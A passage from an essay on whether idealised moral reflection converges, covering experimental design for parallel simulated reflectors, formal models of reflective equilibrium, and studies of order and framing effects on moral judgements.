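V_rest mixes chance with combined effects, as when order sways the nurse but nobody else. With one run per combination, the experimenter can't separate the two. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) let combined effects fall into the error term because its model's computation gave identical results each time, so repeats would have added nothing. If a simulation involves chance, the experimenter can run every combination twice, for 144 runs. Any difference between two runs of the same combination must then come from chance. Skipping the repeats can also inflate a factor's share. *Brittlebench* (2026),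 a study of how much rewording changes language models' answers, therefore treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

Researchers already divide variation this way for language models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) estimated how far persona wording, phrasing, language and other factors each moved a model's position on a political scale from −10 to +10. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of reasoning benchmarks, differences between whole repeats accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance, but roughly a quarter of it was not explained by any design factor. The unexplained share may well be at least as large for moral reflection.

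### Ten arguments and the limits of sampling

Three claims can be put in six orders, but ten arguments can be put in 3,628,800. With four people and three framings, trying every order of the ten arguments would take more than 43 million runs. If the arguments are five objections and five replies, requiring each reply to come after its objection still leaves 113,400 orders.

With ten arguments, ten well-chosen orders are enough to put every argument in every position once and directly after every other argument once. Those runs would show whether the first argument has an unusual influence, or whether an argument works only right after a particular other one. They could miss an effect that depends on a specific sequence of four arguments. To look for such effects, the experimenter has to sample orders at random and accept some uncertainty.

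Suppose n independent runs all reach the common view. If the true rate of departure from that view were p, the chance of seeing no departures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving gives a p of about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no adverse events in a series of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate when n is large.

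If 1,000 random orders produce no departure, the upper bound on the share of orders that would produce one is 0.3 per cent. With ten arguments, that could still be almost 11,000 orders, and someone who could choose the order in which humanity hears the arguments might need only one of them to cause a departure.

The bound also holds only if the runs are independent. If all 72 runs in the population example agreed, the rule would give a limit of about 4 per cent. But those runs involve only four people. If departure depends on the person, there are four independent observations and the exact limit is about 53 per cent, so more than half of humanity might reach some other conclusion.

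Even a tight bound applies only to the distribution that the experimenter sampled. Trying a thousand orders on four European academics would not show how Chinese farmers would respond. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay proposes trying many starting points to see which attractors are common, and warns that the answer depends on how the starting points are chosen. Among arbitrary possible minds, as many might want to increase suffering as want to reduce it. Among minds weighted by how often they evolve, most might want to reduce it, since societies tend to need norms against hurting people. The choice of distribution therefore also affects any later vote among the endpoints.

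### Conclusions in different vocabularies

Endpoints are easy to compare in the population example because each run drops one of three claims. But a reflector might instead follow Parfit and keep all three, using a weaker version of the addition claim. A form with only three options would record her answer wrongly, so it needs a fourth option and a space for comments.

After a thousand years, the runs may use different vocabularies. One might end with a theory of welfare and another with a theory about what the living owe to their ancestors, so comparing their principles word by word would be useless. The experimenter can instead compare the runs' verdicts on a fixed list of cases, much as Muehlhauser suggested that several people publish their judgements on dozens of cases. Choosing the cases before the runs begin prevents the experimenter from picking those on which the runs happen to agree.

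Agreement on the list of cases can mislead. Two views might agree on 38 cases out of 40 but differ on whether to fill the galaxies with people, which matters more than all the other cases combined. Two views can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons and then disagree on a forty-first case. A reflector may also reply that a question rests on a confusion, for example because she no longer thinks worlds can be better or worse. The experimenter should record that answer as given.

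In the retreat that the essay on moral uncertainty describes, the copies write up their insights, but a person who trusts the set-up can also let a copy choose her values when words can't convey what it learned. That may be a good way to make a decision, but it is a poor way to compare two copies, because she can't judge between their conclusions without understanding them.

### When to stop

Some people become certain quickly, which is a problem for the natural rule of stopping when the reflector feels certain. The same essay distinguishes open-minded reflection, which gathers arguments without forming convictions, from conservative reflection, which guards existing convictions. Any reflection that ends has to become more conservative. If there are moral facts, the right time to form a conviction is when one knows enough to see the answer. The essay argues that there probably are none, in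 which case no time is obviously right. It also warns that people in a strange environment may lock in a view on impulse to be done.

Some stopping rules produce disagreements that only look like path dependence. If reflectors stop as soon as their views have been stable for a year, those who happen to hear a satisfying theory early will stop before they meet the objections. If they then disagree with the others, it may be only because they have heard fewer arguments. A better rule requires every reflector to hear all the arguments before stopping.

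The experimenter can also record each reflector's view at fixed times, such as after 1, 10 and 100 years. If the nurse's 18 runs disagree after one year and agree after 100, the order of the arguments had only a temporary effect. If they disagree more each time, longer reflection will probably not help. These records also make it harder to stop the experiment when the results look pleasing.

### Should the runs read one another?

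Isolated runs give the cleanest evidence, because one copy's mistake can't spread to the rest. But an isolated copy that makes an elementary error may build on it for centuries, when another copy could have corrected it in an afternoon.

Deliberators who exchange views can do more than average their opinions. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), language-model agents answered multiple-choice questions in a ring, with each agent reading its neighbour's previous answer. Two standard mathematical models of opinion exchange predict that everyone's confidence in an answer will stay within the group's starting range. In one discussion plotted in the paper, confidence in the correct answer rose above any agent's starting level. But those questions had a known right answer. In ethics, a group whose confidence rises may be discovering something or talking itself into it, and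 the rise alone would not show which.

The way a discussion is run may affect what a group concludes. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found that small language models in debates tended to agree without being told to, and that they agreed more after seven rounds than after three. The moderator's attitude could significantly change the outcome. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), agents acted in sequence on the same task, and a small model's approval rate ranged from about 37 to 96 per cent depending only on the order of the agents. Larger models agreed more closely, but their results still depended on which agent set the initial frame. These results are about present language models, though similar effects are familiar from human committees.

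Contact also makes order harder to study. *When Order Matters* (2026) explains that changing who speaks first in a debate changes what later speakers respond to, so they produce different arguments. Because two debates with the same participants may then contain different information, an experimenter who wants to test order alone needs a fixed script.

A two-stage design gets some of the benefits of both isolation and discussion. In the first stage, all 72 reflectors work alone and the experimenter records their endpoints. In the second, they argue in 12 groups of six, with no contact between groups. If order had decided everything in the first stage, each group could include two reflectors who dropped the first claim, two who dropped the second and two who dropped the third. If all 12 groups then settled on dropping the same claim, they might have found a better argument through discussion.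 If the groups split evenly, with four dropping each claim, discussion would only have replaced 72 accidental results with 12. Either way, the second stage counts as only 12 runs. Even isolated runs may share causes, which would make the effective number of runs smaller than the count.

Another suggestion is to give each branch of reflection a map of all the branches. Path dependence is less troubling for someone who can see where the other paths lead. The reasoner who dropped the quality claim could learn that in another order he would have dropped addition instead. Reasoners on branches with similar problems could also learn from one another. The person who suggested the map thought that each branch might need a boundary to control what enters it from the map.

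The boundary matters because reading the map changes the branches it describes. Suppose 60 of 100 branches hold one view, and after each reading a quarter of the minority joins the majority just because it is the majority. After three readings, about 83 branches hold that view, although none has offered a new argument. A map that listed the arguments without the numbers would reduce this effect. The experimenters should also keep the first map, made before any branch had read one, because later maps partly reflect the influence of earlier ones.

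### Cost, and the people in the simulations

The same computing power could run 72 deliberations of 1,000 years or 720 of 100 years. The shorter runs would give a tighter bound on how often shallow reflection goes wrong, but no information about what happens after year 100. Forking reduces the computation needed, because orders that begin with the same arguments can share a single simulation until they differ. With ten arguments and ten steps per order, running every order takes about 36 million steps without forking and under 10 million with it. However, any accident in the shared part then affects every fork.

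In the long run, the welfare of the people in the simulations may be a more serious problem than computing power. Thomas's *Simulation expectation* cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind with a tiny part of its capacity. Thomas follows the literature in assuming that there might be simulated people with mental lives like ours, without claiming that the question is settled. If there are, 72 runs of 1,000 years contain as much experience as 900 lives of 80 years, and some of it may be lonely or frightening. The original nurse can agree to take part, but her copies will spend the centuries there, and one of them may want to leave.

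It is also unclear whether copies count separately. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises the question but doesn't solve it, and says a full account should also cover copies that are not quite identical or not quite independent. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* compared two identical uploads with one upload running on transistors twice the normal size. The larger transistors seem to add nothing for the person, which suggests the second copy may add nothing either. Others thought there would be two separate people having the same experiences.

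The experimenter can mostly avoid exact copies, since repeating a run exactly provides no new information. Forking also avoids them, because the shared part runs only once. Slightly different copies are unavoidable, because the experiment consists of them. Using reflectors that aren't conscious would remove the problem, if we could be sure they weren't. But if Sobel was right that a person can learn some things about a life only by living it, such reflectors might miss part of what they were meant to consider. An experimenter who thinks the reflectors may be people could also let them go on living after their last report, which would take resources even after the experiment ends.

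## Do formal models of moral reasoning reach the same end from different starts?

The 72 runs with the nurse, the economist, the monk and the farmer are imaginary, but philosophers have already carried out hundreds of thousands of runs with far simpler reasoners. These are computer programs that accept or reject a handful of sentences and revise those choices by fixed rules. Their welfare is not a concern, and a researcher can restart them as often as needed, change one thing and record every endpoint. They cover only a narrow part of moral reflection, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements.

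### A program that looks for reflective equilibrium

Philosophers wrote about reflective equilibrium for decades without saying exactly which adjustment to make when a principle and a judgement conflict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, set out rules exact enough for a computer to follow.

The reasoner in their model accepts, rejects or takes no position on each sentence in a fixed list about one topic. Valid arguments connect the sentences, so accepting one may commit him to accepting or rejecting others. The opinions he begins with are his initial commitments. They can contradict one another in ways he hasn't noticed, but he can't both accept and reject the same sentence. He also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list, along with everything that follows from them.

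A run repeats two steps. The reasoner keeps the current commitments and picks the theory with the highest score, then keeps that theory and picks the commitments with the highest score. If several options tie, the program picks one at random. The run stops when neither step changes anything.

The score Z is a weighted sum of three measures, and the weights add up to 1:

$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

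- Account (A) measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. Count one point for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory on which the reasoner has no position. Divide the total by the number of sentences on the list, square it and subtract the result from 1.
- Systematicity (S) rewards theories that derive a lot from a little. If a theory has p principles and they imply m sentences, including themselves, then S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)². A theory with a single principle always scores 1.
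- Faithfulness (F) measures how close the reasoner has stayed to his initial commitments. Count one point for each one he has dropped or reversed, then divide, square and subtract as for account. New commitments cost nothing.

A commenter in the forum thread *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* wondered whether a person's moral conclusions might keep moving among several positions, without ever settling, as she reconsiders old arguments. That can't happen in this model, because neither step ever lowers the score and a finite list allows only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. Every run must therefore stop. But real people's moral reflection may well lack a score that never falls.

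### One run from start to finish

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from the literature on trolley problems:

- Judge: A judge may not convict and execute someone innocent to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- Switch: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
- Bridge: A bystander must not shove a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
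- Rule: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Rule implies Judge and Bridge and contradicts Switch. The reasoner starts out accepting Judge, Switch and Bridge, with no position on Rule. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. These are the scores of his main options:

| Step | Option | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
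| Choose a theory | Rule alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| | Judge, Switch and Bridge as three principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Revise commitments, with Rule as the theory | Change nothing | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| | Accept Rule, take no position on Switch | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| | Accept Rule, reject Switch | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

Rule contradicts one commitment and adds one sentence on which the reasoner had no position. That gives it 1.3 penalty points out of 4, so its score for fit is 1 − 0.325² = 0.894. His own three judgements would fit better, but three principles are less systematic than one, so he chooses Rule. He then finds that accepting Rule and reversing his verdict on Switch scores highest, so he now thinks that the bystander must let the five workmen die. The theory then implies exactly what he believes, no change improves the score, and the run ends.

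Freivogel also tested weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44. With these, a reasoner who has the same opinions and knows the same arguments reaches the opposite conclusion. His three judgements score 0.972 as a theory and Rule scores 0.951, so he keeps his judgements and rejects Rule. The two reasoners differ only in how much they value simplicity relative to their first judgements. Moorhouse and MacAskill listed this among the choices that idealised reflection leaves open, and the model can't run without a number for it. The weights are therefore part of the starting point, along with the reasoner's opinions.

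A run can also get stuck. With weights of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the reasoner again keeps his three judgements and stops at a score of 0.975. Accepting Rule and rejecting Switch would score 0.981, but he would have to change his theory and his commitments at the same time, because changing either alone lowers the score.

When options tie, chance can affect the outcome. In one example from Beisbart and his co-authors, two incompatible principles each explain three of the reasoner's five initial commitments, and nothing in his opinions favours either principle. The program picks one at random, and the reasoner then gives up the commitments that don't fit it. This is path dependence, because a second run with the same opinions and arguments can end with the rival principle.

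### How often the endpoints match

Beisbart and colleagues mainly wanted to show that reflective equilibrium could be made precise, but they also ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments on a list of seven sentences. In 95 per cent of cases, the run ended at the highest score available from that start. When they used four fixed sets of commitments and varied the weights at random, the figure was 88 per cent. These results show that runs seldom get stuck, but not that different reasoners agree, since the highest score available depends on where a reasoner started.

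Freivogel tested directly whether different starting points lead to agreement. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments over seven placeholder sentences and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments, for 26,000 starting points in total. He counted only endpoints in full equilibrium, meaning that no other state scores higher and the theory implies exactly the reasoner's commitments. About half of the starting points, 13,621, led to at least one such endpoint.

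Freivogel left out the endpoints that fall short of reflective equilibrium's own standard, because critics can't fairly blame the method for them. That makes sense in a debate about whether reflective equilibrium justifies beliefs. But someone who runs many copies of herself will get those endpoints too, and Freivogel's rates don't measure how often they agree.

Of the 13,621 starting points, 10,440 (77 per cent) led to only one full equilibrium, however the program broke ties. For the other 23 per cent, a random choice could change the conclusion. Two reasoners with different initial commitments agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each reasoner had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27 per cent) shared the same one. The 77 per cent rate is relevant to copies of a single person, and the 27 per cent rate to different people.

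Reasoners who ended in different places had often moved closer together. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Seven per cent of the pairs were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end. Part of this rise came from reasoners removing their own contradictions, which they could do without moving closer to each other. A pair counts as incompatible whenever either reasoner contradicts himself, and random opinions often contain contradictions. Average sentence-by-sentence similarity also rose, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 17 per cent of the pairs that were compatible at the start became incompatible through reflection.

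Freivogel also started the model from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments on each of 30 networks. In a typical network, 870 starts led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different endpoints. So the model has attractors, and the critics who feared as many conclusions as starting points were wrong about it. But in all 30 networks, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another.

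### The effect of the weights

Freivogel repeated the simulations with five settings of the weights. The last column shows the median number of endpoints across the 30 networks.

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | One start, one endpoint | Two starts, same endpoint | Compatible at start → end | Endpoints per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
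| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

The first column of results barely changes, but agreement between different reasoners ranges from 15 to 34 per cent and is highest when they give the most weight to systematicity. Freivogel's explanation is that few theories imply a lot from few principles, so reasoners that strongly favour such theories have fewer possible end points. Some of the agreement therefore comes from a preference for simplicity that the programmer gave all of them. Agreement might well be lower between reasoners with different weights, a case the table doesn't cover.

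Critics of reflective equilibrium, including Richard Brandt, have objected that it is too conservative because people end up close to where they started. In the model, how close they stay depends on the weight given to faithfulness to their initial opinions. If that weight is zero, those opinions count for nothing, and the best states are all the single-principle theories together with their implications. Some weight on faithfulness is therefore needed to keep people from adopting an arbitrary simple theory, although it also preserves their disagreements.

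Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, checked how far the model's behaviour depends on such details. They compared the original with three variants. In one, penalties grow in proportion to the misfit instead of with its square. In another, the reasoner considers changing only one sentence at each step, which is closer to what people can manage. The third combines both changes. According to the study's *Introduction*, they tried all four versions with 36 settings of the weights, lists of six to nine sentences, 200 networks of arguments and 20 sets of initial commitments for each network, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. When options tied, they followed every branch, up to a limit of 400, which produced 4,136,547 branches, or about seven per set-up.

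They found that the results depended so much on the length of the list and the weights that they could not say which version performs best overall. Freivogel's 77 and 27 per cent therefore apply to particular settings, and we should not expect them to carry over to human reflection. Another reason for caution is that many of these reasoners stopped reflecting while still contradicting themselves. According to the chapter *Consistency*, only about 73 per cent of endpoints in the original version had consistent commitments, compared with roughly 55 per cent of the random starting points.

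Full agreement may also be more than people need. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, gave many simulated citizens the same network of arguments and tested when all or most of them would accept one sentence, representing a conception of justice, whatever else they believed. The philosopher John Rawls hoped that people with different religions and moral outlooks could agree on such a conception. He assumed that each outlook would have to support it, not just leave room for it. Lohse's results fit that assumption, though he treats them as a benchmark because the model is highly idealised.

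### Reasoners who take cases one at a time

In all of these simulations the reasoner sees every sentence and argument at once, so the arguments have no order that could affect the result. Freivogel points out that ties are the only source of path dependence. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model (*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, 2023), cases arrive one after another, as thought experiments do.

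Each case in their model is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which another case may differ and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the reasoner should accept or reject them. He sorts each case by his principle unless an intuition conflicts with it. If they conflict, he can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, or change the central case or the tolerance. He never reopens a verdict, and he drops the intuition about a postponed case when that case comes back, so every reasoner eventually finishes with a principle that fits all his verdicts.

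Two of them could start with the same central case and still come to disagree. Suppose they judge when it is permissible to kill one person, using four features: the victim would have died anyway, the death is a side effect, more lives are saved than lost, and the victim consented. Their central case is yes, yes, yes, no, and they accept any killing that differs from it on at most one feature. They then consider a case with the features no, yes, yes, yes. Both feel that this killing is permissible, but it differs from the central case on two features. One reasoner changes the first feature of his central case to "no", and the other changes the last to "yes". Either change brings the new case within one difference, and neither is a mistake. Next they consider the man on the bridge, who is healthy, doesn't consent and would die as a means of saving five others: no, no, yes, no. If neither has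 an intuition about this case, the first reasoner will accept the killing, because it differs from his new central case on one feature. The second will reject it, because it differs from his on three.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten reasoners who never communicated and counted how many different endpoints each group reached. Groups whose members began with different principles averaged close to ten endpoints. Starting from the same principle reduced that number, and did so more than hearing the cases in the same order. But the groups still split, and they split more when more cases came with intuitions, since each intuition could create another conflict. Reasoners who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more than those who changed their central case, but some lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases.

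Groups regularly reached one or a few endpoints only when their members shared the same starting principle, habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of features by importance, proportion of cases with intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people share all this. They also tried clustering intuitions around a key feature, for example by having every case that seemed acceptable share it. This helped groups converge when few cases came with intuitions, but made no visible difference when more than about a tenth of cases did.

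In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath granted for the sake of argument that each person would reach a unique equilibrium, and pointed out that people might still disagree because they start from different beliefs. This may look like a defect in the method, since one might expect a good method to bring together rational people who follow it perfectly. Baumgaertner and Lassiter agree that people may diverge but dispute the explanation. In their model, reasoners with the same starting point diverge too, because the method lets them resolve the same conflict in different ways. Kelly and McGrath also considered whether starting from justified beliefs would be enough. Baumgaertner and Lassiter represent this by giving everyone the same principle, intuitions and order of cases, and the reasoners still diverge. Kelly and McGrath could reply that shared beliefs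 need not be justified, and that the model does not represent justification.

The ban on reopening verdicts probably matters more. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should find agreement even harder. The ban makes it easier for each reasoner to finish, but it also makes early accidents permanent, because a reasoner who accepted the killing on the bridge can never go back to it after hearing a better argument. Freivogel's reasoners can revise anything at every step, and most reach a single endpoint from a given start. People do reopen old verdicts, but reluctantly and not all at once, so their path dependence in small problems may fall between that of the two models.

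### What the models leave out

The most important omission from these models is new concepts. Freivogel's reasoners choose among seven sentences that they have from the beginning, while a real application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements. A hundred sentences allow more than 10⁴⁷ sets of commitments and many more ties, which Freivogel expects to produce many more endpoints. Over a thousand years, reflectors would also invent concepts, and those in different runs would invent different ones. The models therefore probably make agreement look easier than it is. Sometimes a new concept would help. For example, Parfit's idea that one world could be *not worse* than another let a reasoner keep a version of all three claims about population, but reasoners who never thought of it would still have to drop one.

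The reasoners also agree on which arguments are valid and notice every implication. People dispute both, so this too makes the models overstate agreement.

The models represent emotion only as an intuition that a reasoner has or lacks. No commitment in the Beisbart model is stronger than any other, although its designers say that adding strengths would be easy. Most people feel far more strongly that torturing a child is wrong than that one distribution of welfare beats another. Strong feelings that nearly everyone shares would keep runs from diverging, so the models probably understate agreement on questions like torture. Random initial commitments probably also lead the models to understate agreement, because real people start out much more alike, and Freivogel found that more similar starts led to more similar endpoints. Where feelings are weak or vary with temperament, as they may in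 population ethics, leaving them out could bias the results either way. Moods that change during a run would add differences even between copies of one person.

The reasoners in these models cannot persuade one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that reasoners who told each other their principles and verdicts would agree faster and more reliably, especially if a few of them were influential. If so, people who talk to one another would agree more than the models predict. Freivogel leaves open whether contact would bring consensus or polarisation. The omission is harmless for runs that an experimenter deliberately keeps apart. But a run may itself consist of a group deliberating, and its endpoint could then depend on who speaks first or argues most fluently. The models leave this out, so such runs are probably more path-dependent than the models predict.

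## How much do order and framing move people's moral judgements?

Psychologists test the effects of order and framing by giving two groups of people the same moral material in different orders or wordings. If they assign people at random, the groups start out alike on average, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the order or wording. These experiments are the closest human equivalent of parallel runs, although each run lasts only a few minutes.

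### Trolley problems for philosophers

Until the early 2010s, almost all such experiments used people without philosophical training, so philosophers could reply that experts would be less easily swayed. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this reply the expertise defence and notes that researchers can easily test it by giving experts the same cases.

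Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some of the dilemmas contrasted killing one person as a means of saving several with killing one as a side effect of saving them. In one set of these dilemmas, 70 per cent of participants rated the two kinds of killing as equally good or bad if they saw the means cases first, compared with 54 per cent if they saw the side-effect cases first. Order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

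At the end, participants judged some general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing as a means is morally worse than killing as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62 per cent of those who saw side-effect cases first endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw means cases first. They seemed to have fitted the principle to their verdicts on the cases, which depended on the order. Among people outside universities, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

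Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone saw Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. Half also saw Push, in which someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, and the other half saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

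| Measure | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Gave Push and Switch the same rating | 24% | 45% |
| Gave Drop and Switch the same rating | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists who gave the pair the same rating | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers who gave the pair the same rating | 42% | 52% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% |
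| Non-philosophers who endorsed double effect | 51% | 58% |

On average, people rated diverting the boxcar as slightly good when they judged it first and slightly bad when they judged it second. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For Switch, d was 0.62, which puts the average person who judged it first at about the 73rd percentile of those who judged it second. Order affected ratings of Drop less (0.31) and Push least (0.18).

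Expertise in philosophy didn't reduce order effects. The sample was big enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small difference between philosophers and others, and none appeared. Ethics specialists seemed to be swayed more than other philosophers, though this could be chance. Forty per cent of philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and double effect, and order affected them just as much.

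Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long, typically 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. They gave both cases in the pair the same rating less often (39 per cent against 54), so the instruction did change their answers, but the order effect was no smaller. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still suspected that people's judgements become stable at some level of expertise but found no evidence of such a level.

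### Was the information the same?

The two groups had different information when they rated Switch, so the gap between 3.2 and 4.2 isn't quite path dependence. Those who rated it second had already read about the hiker and may have learned something from the comparison. The thought of pushing a man to his death may have reminded them that the man on the side track also dies for the sake of others.

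The question about double effect is a better test, because participants answered it after reading both cases. The 2012 result for this question did not recur in 2015. The gap among philosophers was 3 points in the opposite direction, and the confidence interval excluded a gap as large as the original 16 points. But the 2015 questionnaire included different cases and asked half the participants to reflect, which may have affected the answers. Only 66 philosophers who didn't already know of the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle it.

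Learning is a weaker explanation for the philosophers' ratings, since most of them had known the cases for years. In the 2015 sample, 77 per cent said they were familiar with both trolley problems and double effect, and order effects were as large among them as among the rest. Unless the two-minute questionnaire taught them something new, they were applying the same knowledge differently on different occasions.

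Order also seems to shift judgements mostly in one direction. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel argued in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) that it affects only actions people normally accept, and only when a case they reject comes immediately before. In their experiment, 32 per cent of those who began with the most acceptable case said the agent shouldn't turn the trolley, against 68 per cent of those who began with the least acceptable one. For pushing the man, the figures were 76 and 80 per cent. Each group had only 25 people, and the larger 2015 sample did show a small effect on Push, so their claim is too strong. But if the effect runs mostly one way, shuffling the cases across many runs won't cancel it, and the average verdict on Switch will be harsher than if everyone had seen Switch alone.

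### Saving five or killing one

Experimenters can also change the wording without changing the facts. In an example from Daily Nous, Carl sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants say whether Carl should make the noises, which are described as resulting in either the swimmers "being saved" or the fisherman "being killed", depending on the version.

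The best-known test of this kind comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the 2015 version, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one with a one in four chance of saving all 800. When the options were worded in terms of people saved, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble. When they were worded in terms of deaths, 79 per cent did. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

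One defence of these answers is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "600 people will die" as at least 600. The certain option then does sound better in the "saved" wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the effect should then depend only on the wording in front of the reader. But when participants went on to a similar problem with the opposite wording, their answers moved toward those favoured by the wording they had seen first. Experts who knew the numbers were meant as exact should also have been less affected, but they weren't.

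It is harder to say how far these results generalise. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, comparing positive and negative wording. Where different people saw each wording, the average effect was d = 0.50. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, probably because journals prefer striking results. A statistical correction that filled in 93 missing results lowered the estimate to 0.22. An effect of that size would turn an even split under one wording into roughly 59 to 41 under the other.

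Scenarios that involved no risk to life showed almost as large an effect as those that did. But about 85 per cent of the results in the meta-analysis came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so the average is much weaker evidence about other moral questions. The average also covers only the effect of wording, not of order.

### Do most judgements survive?

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argued that philosophers had exaggerated how unreliable framing makes moral intuitions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that this unreliability means moral intuitions need independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that whether framing makes them unreliable depends on how often a different frame (a different order or wording) would have changed a person's judgement.

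One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man lies about a defective car to a buyer, who is a stranger in one version and a friend in another. When people read the stranger version first and the friend version last, 88 per cent thought it worse to lie to the friend. In the opposite order, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point difference as the chance that a random participant would have answered differently in the other order, so 78 per cent would not have. Across 30 statistically significant effects, an average of 80 per cent would not have changed their answer. She thought this was probably good enough for intuitions to have some initial justification, and well above the 55 per cent that Sinnott-Armstrong had called too low.

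McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, objected that a difference between two groups doesn't measure the chance that a particular person's judgement depends on the frame. In the car example, 22 per cent of people would change their judgement if everybody who changed did so in the same direction. But if 34 per cent think it worse to lie to the friend only in the first order, and 12 per cent only in the second, the group totals would be the same and 46 per cent would change. Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how many judgements would stay the same under a different frame in these experiments.

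Her choice of studies affects the figure in both directions. She left out tests that found no effect, and including them would have raised it. She also left out questions about which option people would choose, such as the disease problem, because choosing an option is not the same as judging it right. Her method gives 53 per cent for the philosophers who faced that problem in 2015, which is below even Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold.

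To find out whose judgements would change, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results, on the whole, strengthened the evidence. But participants may remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it.

Demaree-Cotton also pointed out that a 20 per cent rate of change could mean either that everyone has a one in five chance of being swayed on each question, or that a fifth of people are always swayed and the rest never are. Over ten questions, 11 per cent of people would never be swayed in the first case (if the questions are independent), and 80 per cent in the second. She suspected the truth was in between. The difference affects who should take part in parallel runs, since a person who is never swayed could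 manage with fewer runs.

People's judgements about these cases may also be unusually easy to shift. Demaree-Cotton pointed to research outside ethics in which framing had little effect on strongly held attitudes or on matters that involved people personally. Trolley problems are strange and hard, and few people have a personal stake in the answer. She expected a belief such as that torturing a child is wrong to be much more stable. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a situation matter morally. Perhaps reflectors will agree about which features matter but disagree about how to weigh them.

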